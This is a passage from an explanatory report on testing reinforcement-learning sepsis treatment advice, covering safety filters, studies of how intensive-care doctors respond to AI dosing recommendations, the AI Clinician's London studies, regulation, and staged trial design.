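Sometimes patient records make a limit hard to verify. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) checked cases from MIMIC-IV against guideline rules and found that only 13% met a one-hour limit for antibiotics. Many patients had received antibiotics before the recorded onset of sepsis, which the rule counted as non-compliant.

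Replay can test only one decision at a time. If the filter changes a dose at noon, the four o'clock readings still reflect the dose the doctor gave.

In shadow mode, a hospital can count how often the filter alters a recommendation, blocks it without a replacement or refers the case to a doctor. The counts should be separate for the sickest patients, as these invented figures for 10,000 recommendations show:

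| SOFA score | Recommendations | Unchanged | Altered | Blocked | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or lower | 9,500 | 8,930 (94%) | 380 | 95 | 95 |
| Above 15 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 75 | 50 | 125 |

The filter leaves 92% of recommendations unchanged overall, but it changes half of those for the sickest patients. The limits could be too tight, or the policy could be poor for these patients. To find out, clinicians can compare the original and altered doses without knowing which is which. If they often prefer the original, the limit is probably too strict. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* measures how often a policy increases treatment appropriately when a patient deteriorates. Comparing that rate with and without the filter would show how much necessary treatment the limits prevent.

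Reviewers also have to check recommendations the filter left unchanged, because it may have missed dangerous ones. If they check 300 at random and find none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That would be about 92 dangerous doses among the 9,180 unchanged recommendations in the table.

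## What has happened when clinicians were given the advice?

Estimates of a policy's value assume that patients receive the doses it recommends. In a hospital, a doctor sees the advice first and may follow all, part or none of it. The benefit to patients therefore depends partly on how well doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones. Several groups have tested this with intensive-care clinicians, using past or simulated patients.

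### Taking half of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital group. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were still in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who aren't doctors but make many of the same decisions.

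Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluid and vasopressor doses of four past patients. They made the first decision without advice and the second with a recommendation in words. For the third, they also saw a chart of the readings that had most influenced the patient's assigned state. For the fourth, the recommendation came with a ranking of five treatments instead of the chart, and showed roughly how often doctors had chosen each one.

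The team picked moments when the policy's advice differed from what past doctors had most often chosen. Clinicians made the same choice as the policy about 42% of the time with the advice, compared with 33% without it. They rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but didn't agree with it more often. The higher ratings are hard to interpret because the explanations always came last, when the clinicians had got used to the system.

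Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case, and two let it influence every decision. Three either followed it fully or disregarded it, depending on how unsure they were. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, such as accepting the recommended vasopressor but adding fluid, or giving fluid first and waiting to see whether the vasopressor was still necessary. The advice had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions in which clinicians saw it.

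Negotiation makes a policy harder to evaluate. A doctor who gives the recommended vasopressor dose but a different amount of fluid has chosen another of the 25 treatments, which may have a much lower Q-value or hardly any support in the records. An off-policy estimate for the policy doesn't measure how patients would fare under this mix of the policy's choices and the doctor's.

Many of the clinicians' objections were about the AI Clinician's design. One said that giving 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking the patient sooner. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, to see whether more fluid would help. It's reasonable for a doctor to wait for the result of such a test before following the advice.

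### Do explanations change the dose?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured changes in dose instead of agreement. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the readings that most influenced it.

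The table shows how far prescriptions differed, on average, from those for the same patients without extra information:

| Extra information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A rate of 90 millilitres an hour adds up to 360 millilitres over four hours, enough to move a patient from no fluid to the AI Clinician's second-highest level. The figures count differences in both directions, so they include some ordinary disagreement between doctors. The shifts were statistically significant when doctors were shown the AI's advice but not when they were shown other doctors' doses. The two sources suggested different doses, which makes this comparison less informative. The explanation had no measurable additional effect.

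Doctors' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. Asked how likely they were to use such a system, senior doctors averaged 2.2 out of 5 and trainees 2.6, although the advice had just influenced their prescriptions. Their ratings of the explanations didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't rely on a questionnaire to find out whether an explanation works.

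Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than their usual choice, but varied more when it was higher. Presumably some doctors moved towards the higher dose while others kept to their usual one.

### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Many proposals for learned treatment policies rely on the doctor's veto as the last safeguard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients, 228 cases in total.

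The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so they knew which doses were dangerous. In 152 cases the advice was safe, and in 76 it recommended far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. Doctors first prescribed doses for the next hour, then saw the advice with four kinds of explanation and prescribed again. They also had to say whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

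The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where the doctor would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion. The doctors would not have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help either. Asking for help is a good response, but it protects the patient only if the colleague answers in time.

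Suppose these rates held on a ward where 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Refusing a safe dose does no harm if the doctor's own choice is just as good. But if the policy were better than doctors, which is the reason for installing it, these refusals would reduce its benefit.

Doctors would probably catch fewer errors on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share doctors stopped. One recommendation in three was unsafe, so the doctors had reason to stay alert. They also had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the system prospectively.

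Extreme doses are also the ones a runtime filter should block. If a hospital has such a filter, doctors will mostly face subtler errors. The experiment doesn't show how many of those they would notice, so we can't assume they would catch 83% of the errors the filter misses.

Doctors can be influenced by a recommended dose even when they reject it. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 µg per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Part of the difference is because the safe doses were closer to what doctors had already chosen. The doctors who changed their prescriptions most after unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, and on a real ward that opinion might have corrected the dose.

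In one unsafe case per doctor, the simulated nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had wanted to stop. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result matters because doctors on a ward don't make these decisions alone.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of these doctors looked. The data come from the same experiment, so they don't confirm its results independently. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations compared with 704), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference the study was too small to confirm.

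Festor and colleagues also report that doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors may have simply compared the suggested dose with the one they had just prescribed. If so, having doctors choose a dose before they see the policy's, as in the workflow of Jia's group, could protect patients better than an explanation does. Festor's experiment can't confirm this, because every doctor prescribed first and also saw the explanations.

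### When doctors improve on bad advice

The largest of these experiments suggests that even poor advice can be useful. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes an experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians received four to six complicated cases from MIMIC-IV. The system behind the advice finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It doesn't use reinforcement learning.

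On old records, weighted importance sampling estimated this system's overall value at 2.97 points above the doctors'. But its value was 2.98 points below theirs in patients with abnormal results in at least five organ systems, and 1.43 points below where the plausible treatments differed widely. Neither deficit is statistically significant on its own, but in both groups the system did significantly worse, relative to doctors, than in simpler cases. There was no such drop in patients with high SOFA scores, which measure severity rather than complexity.

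Five experts who hadn't seen the advice rated every possible treatment for each case, and the study counted the top-rated ones as optimal. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and decided one randomly chosen case without any:

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
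| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better decisions than they would have by following it. They also did better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). But no kind of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice (for the single recommendation, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple tests).

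The recommendation seems to have made the physicians reconsider their decisions. The share who chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor (p = 0.09) and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. One physician wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

Clinicians also relied on the advice too much. The share who chose exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. There were only six cases. Moving one step away from a bad recommendation helps only if a good treatment is next to it, which may be less common in other patients.

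Several physicians disliked seeing contradictory options presented with similar confidence. This suggests that a longer list can make a decision harder without improving it, which is a concern for systems that offer doctors several options, such as the set-valued policy of Tang and colleagues. The study didn't test that policy, whose options should all be nearly as good as the best.

The case study *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found that clinicians resented advice on standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all. They were more open to advice on decisions that allow more discretion, such as how much fluid to give, but those are also the decisions for which the records are hardest to interpret.

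### The AI Clinician in London

None of these experiments gave a learned policy's advice to doctors while they were treating real patients. Imperial College London planned to do this with the AI Clinician in two steps, XP1 and XP2. The registry record for XP1, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, includes an estimate that the system could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms, far less than the improvement estimated in 2018.

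Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the record for the second step, also describes how XP1 worked. The two studies compare as follows:

| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Two NHS hospital trusts in London | Four intensive-care units in the same trusts |
| Planned size | 15 | 64 |
| How doctors see the advice | Off-duty doctors review batches of patient data | Doctors use a dedicated computer at the bedside, in real time |
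| Effect on treatment | None: the doctors on duty don't see the advice | The doctor may change the prescription |
| Main measures | Missing data, delays and faults; reviewers' doses before and after they see the advice; whether the advice looks too high or too low | Missing data, delays and faults; whether the dose looks right; whether the doctor will change the prescription or would stop an automatic dose |

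XP1 is a test in shadow mode. The study protocol, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, is dated March 2022, and the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* lists a duration of about one year and seven months. The registry copy still lists the study as recruiting, but the XP2 record refers to it in the past tense.

XP2's status is also unclear. One copy of its record lists it as not yet recruiting. Syfrah (2023), a website that tracks trials, lists its status as unknown and says that the study was due to run from February to June 2023 and that its record has not changed since that February. Neither study appears to have published results, which leaves no public evidence of how the AI Clinician performs on live patients. The missing results don't mean that the system failed, since studies also stall for lack of money, staff or access to hospital software.

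Even with results, the studies could answer only limited questions. If the 15 in XP1 are patients and none receives dangerous advice, the true share of patients who would receive it could still be as high as 18% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). XP1 is more useful for testing whether the software can obtain its inputs from a working hospital.

XP2 asks doctors whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it, as in the simulation. The answers would show how often doctors disagree strongly with the real AI Clinician, whose advice researchers have not labelled safe or unsafe in advance. But only experienced doctors can take part, whereas the two doctors who gave in to the simulated nurse were junior.

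Both studies exclude patients who are not to receive full treatment. A hospital that used the system routinely would need its own reliable way to recognise these patients and withhold the advice.

XP2 also leaves out nurses, who are due to take part in later studies. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive-care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. The AI Clinician recommends a dose, so a hospital has to decide what the nurse should do when that dose conflicts with the doctor's target.

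### Warning systems and treatment advice under the law

Software that detects sepsis has come much further than software that recommends how to treat it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis warning system in May 2026, whereas *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

Warning systems are easier to test and to accept. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that TREWS, an alert from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, detected more cases than other AI tools and that more clinicians adopted it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that such alerts have succeeded because developers can check them against diagnoses, they help staff set priorities, and doctors can ignore any they distrust. Alerts can still do harm.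 Festor and colleagues cite a warning system for kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened outcomes in use.

In the United States, clearance generally means that the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require proof that patients live longer. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. A dosing policy may not meet this condition if the doctor has only a minute to decide and the advice comes from a neural network. The exemption covers only software that gives advice, so it excludes software that controls a pump.

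The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its errors could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and is class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so a developer would struggle to justify a low class. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine devices in these classes. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight once its rules for such devices apply. The simulation results suggest that an assessor should check both that a doctor oversees the software and how many of its errors the doctor catches.

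In Britain, software with a medical purpose is also regulated as a medical device, by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. A study of an unapproved device generally needs the agency's agreement as well as ethical approval. Festor and colleagues note that regulators want a clear statement of what such software is for. This statement could include conditions such as the group's suggestion that some tools may suit junior doctors only if a senior colleague is available.

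None of these systems requires a randomised trial in every case, so a hospital may have to insist on stronger evidence than the law requires.

### From replay to a randomised trial

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a protocol for testing advice on ventilated patients, notes that hospitals may want some sign that a system works before they test it, but early research rarely provides one. Testing in stages addresses this problem, because each stage exposes patients to slightly more risk than the last, and its results have to justify moving to the next.

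The XP1 record describes simulation, then shadow mode, then advice that doctors can see, and the XP2 record adds a large randomised trial. HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* lists a project at Imperial that tests the system on old data. The measures below for shadow mode and supervised advice come mainly from XP1 and XP2, and the measures for the other stages are illustrations. The stopping rules in the last column are also illustrations, because the registry records contain none.

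| Stage | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on old records | Missing inputs; doses the filter changes; dangerous doses among 300 that doctors review | Reviewers find a dangerous dose that passed the filter |
| Simulation | Safe and unsafe doses that doctors stop | Doctors miss more unsafe doses than a limit set in advance |
| Shadow mode | Missing data, delays and faults; whether doctors find the doses too high or too low | Essential inputs are missing for more than 5% of requests, or a dangerous dose passes the filter |
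| Supervised advice | Doctor's dose before and after the advice; doses the doctor would stop | Independent reviewers link a serious injury to the advice |
| Randomised trial | Deaths within 90 days | Deaths are clearly higher with the advice at a planned check |

If a project stops before the trial, the developers can correct the fault and repeat the stage. They should use new patients, because a system adjusted to pass one set of cases will perform better on those cases than on others. Simulation should be a separate stage because it is the only ethical way to measure how doctors respond to deliberately dangerous advice.

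A rule that ended the study when doctors rejected too much of the advice would need a carefully chosen threshold, because doctors also reject safe advice. In the simulation, they would have stopped 29% of safe recommendations. With 64 evaluations, the planned size of XP2, chance alone could easily raise that share to 40%. A threshold of 20% would probably end the study even if all the advice were safe.

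The randomised trial would need about 12,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction in mortality. This assumes a baseline mortality of 19.2%, based on the XP1 record's figures of about 250,000 sepsis patients and 48,000 deaths a year in the UK.

That calculation assumes the advice has its full effect in every patient. In Festor's simulation, doctors changed their prescription in only 46% of cases after seeing the advice. If patients benefit only when the prescription changes, the overall reduction in deaths falls to 4.6% and the trial needs about 61,000 patients.

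Randomising individual patients would also cause problems, because a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. Whole units could instead switch the advice on and off for set periods, much as in the VASSPR vasopressin trial. This design often needs even more patients, because those in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes.

Measuring the quality of doctors' decisions takes far fewer patients than measuring patient outcomes, but better decisions may not improve outcomes. According to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. The gap between decision quality and outcomes could be wider in sepsis, because experts can't be sure which dose is best.

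The trial also needs separate stopping rules for benefit and harm. Many trials stop early for benefit only if the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, for example with p below 0.001. If the trial of 12,700 patients used the same threshold for harm, it would stop at the halfway point only if mortality were about 3.3 percentage points higher with the advice, or roughly 100 extra deaths. With a threshold of two standard errors, it would stop at about 2 points, or 63 extra deaths. The looser threshold is more likely to stop the trial by mistake when the advice is harmless, so the independent committee monitoring the data has to agree on it before the first patient enrolls.
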